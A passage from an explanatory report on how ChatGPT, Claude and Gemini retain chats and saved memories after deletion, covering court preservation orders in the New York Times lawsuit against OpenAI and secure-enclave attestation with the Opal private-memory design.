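| The chat, if the user does nothing | Stays on personal accounts | Stays in the chat history | Expires after 18 months by default |
| Memory made from a deleted chat | Separate saved memories stay until the user deletes them | Entries stay until the user deletes them | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
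| Main exceptions | De-identified chats, security and legal duties | Content flagged by safety systems, legal duties | Chats that human reviewers have seen, kept for up to three years |

In ChatGPT and Claude, then, deleting a chat does not remove everything saved from it. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then look for the same fact in other chats, files and connected apps. If the pharmacist deletes only the chat, the saved memory remains with no set date for deletion. Deleting only the memory leaves the chat in place, and ChatGPT may still draw on it if the setting for referring to past chats is on.

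OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. That period starts only when the user deletes the memory itself, so it doesn't limit how long a memory can outlast the chat it came from.

OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats, which covers chats it has already separated from the user's account, could matter a great deal for someone like the pharmacist. If de-identification removed only names and account details, the text could still contain the town, the job and the illness, which together fit only one person. Google also disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and deleting the chat later doesn't delete the reviewed copy.

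One setting in Claude's current system deletes by subject instead of by source. Claude doesn't save health and other sensitive topics by default, but users can allow it to. According to Anthropic, if users later turn the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. This would cover the son's illness whichever chat it came from, provided the software had classified the entry as sensitive, which it might not do for a line about a two-hour drive on Tuesdays.

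Businesses that use Claude can set a retention period for chats. In the newest version of the product, that period also applies to most memory entries, but it runs from an entry's last update. If the hospital set a 90-day limit and Claude updated its entry about the pharmacist's family every month, the entry could last for years after the original chat had expired. The software can remove parts of an entry and keep the rest, so older details might disappear sooner.

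These terms can change quickly. In August 2026, turning off memory for a whole organisation permanently deleted everyone's entries. By November, it only stopped Claude from using them. Employees can't view or delete their entries while memory is off, but Claude can use them again if an owner turns it back on. A hospital that relied on the switch to delete its staff's entries would have needed to notice the change.

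Users who don't want to depend on deletion can start a temporary chat. ChatGPT doesn't create memories from these chats, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours. Neither suits someone who wants help with the same problem over many months.

### When a court requires preservation

A court can order an operator to keep what it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

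At a hearing in January, Judge Wang had refused a request to preserve everything and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing users' wishes and privacy laws. By May, it still had not told the court whether it would voluntarily set the deleted logs aside. The publishers had by then argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant.

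OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It did not affect business customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. The promise to delete chats within 30 days did not protect everyone else, because OpenAI had made that promise subject to its legal duties.

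*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to set aside new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

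In October 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it was still storing some user data from April to September. The data went back to April presumably because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still within the 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. Only a small legal and security team could open the data. If the pharmacist had deleted a chat in June 2025, its text might still exist, depending on which country the pharmacist was in. The model couldn't read the stored text, so asking ChatGPT would not have shown that it still existed.

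A company's opponents in court can also obtain the logs it keeps. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate the filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and news articles.

The publishers have also accused OpenAI of deleting too much. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reported in July 2026 that they had asked the court to penalise the company for hiding and destroying evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the accusation includes deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to keep text that its users want deleted.

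### Proof from secure hardware

Users normally have to take the operator's word that it has deleted something. Secure hardware can replace some of that trust. An enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside it. The processor can also produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. A summariser could use one like this:

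1. The developer publishes the summariser's code, and outside experts check that it saves the summary and nothing else.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor calculates its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
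5. If they match, the device encrypts the conversation so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
6. The program writes the summary, saves it and erases the conversation from the enclave's memory.

Several companies have begun to run AI models on such hardware, including Apple with its Private Cloud Compute service. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), which describes a private memory for personal assistants, also names Google and Anthropic. The hardware can hide a user's request from the company while the model answers it. Long-term memory is harder to protect, because space inside an enclave is expensive and most of the data must be stored on an ordinary disk outside.

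Opal encrypts that data, but encryption alone would let the operator see which records the enclave fetches. The fetched records resemble the question in meaning, so the pattern of fetches can reveal almost as much as the question. Opal therefore uses oblivious RAM, a technique that reads and writes a fixed number of encrypted blocks for each request, whichever records the request needs.

Kaviani and colleagues prove that this works against an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave. In their security test, the attacker chooses two sets of data of equal size, and Opal stores one of them. The attacker's chance of guessing which one is at most

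1/2 + a negligible amount

which is practically a coin toss. The attacker can still see when the user stores something and when they ask a question. In the researchers' tests, Opal took 2.32 seconds to answer a question and 0.94 seconds to store a new memory, and a major AI provider is considering it for millions of users.

Opal periodically writes summaries inside the enclave, but it also keeps the original text so that the model can look things up. The assistant could still find the son's illness, though the operator could not. A designer who wanted the text gone could use the same kind of hardware to run a summariser that saves only its summary. The attestation would show that the approved program had run, and anyone who read the code could confirm that it doesn't store the original text.

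This evidence depends on the enclave being secure. Kaviani and colleagues assume it is and exclude attacks in which someone infers what an enclave is doing from its timing, its use of shared caches or its power consumption. Newer chips make many of these attacks harder, but some remain possible. The attestation also covers only what happens in the enclave, so it can't show whether the pharmacist's app saved the conversation before sending it.

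It also can't show that older copies no longer exist. The operator could copy the encrypted disk before a deletion and keep the copy. Opal can detect an attempt to restore old data, because the counter on the user's device would no longer match, but this doesn't destroy the copy. Destroying the user's encryption key would make every copy unreadable. But Opal derives the encryption for all of a user's data from a single secret, so this would erase the whole memory, not just session 2.

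Above all, an attestation can't show that a summary is free of personal details. It can prove that a particular language model ran with a particular prompt, but running in an enclave doesn't stop the model from writing down the son's illness. Opal's proof concerns only what the operator can see, so it would hold whether or not the summary named the illness.

Attestation is much more informative when a memory has fixed fields, because a matching fingerprint can confirm that the program accepts only the four-field form and saves nothing else. The pharmacist's own device could check this without access to the provider's servers, as long as someone trustworthy had read the code.
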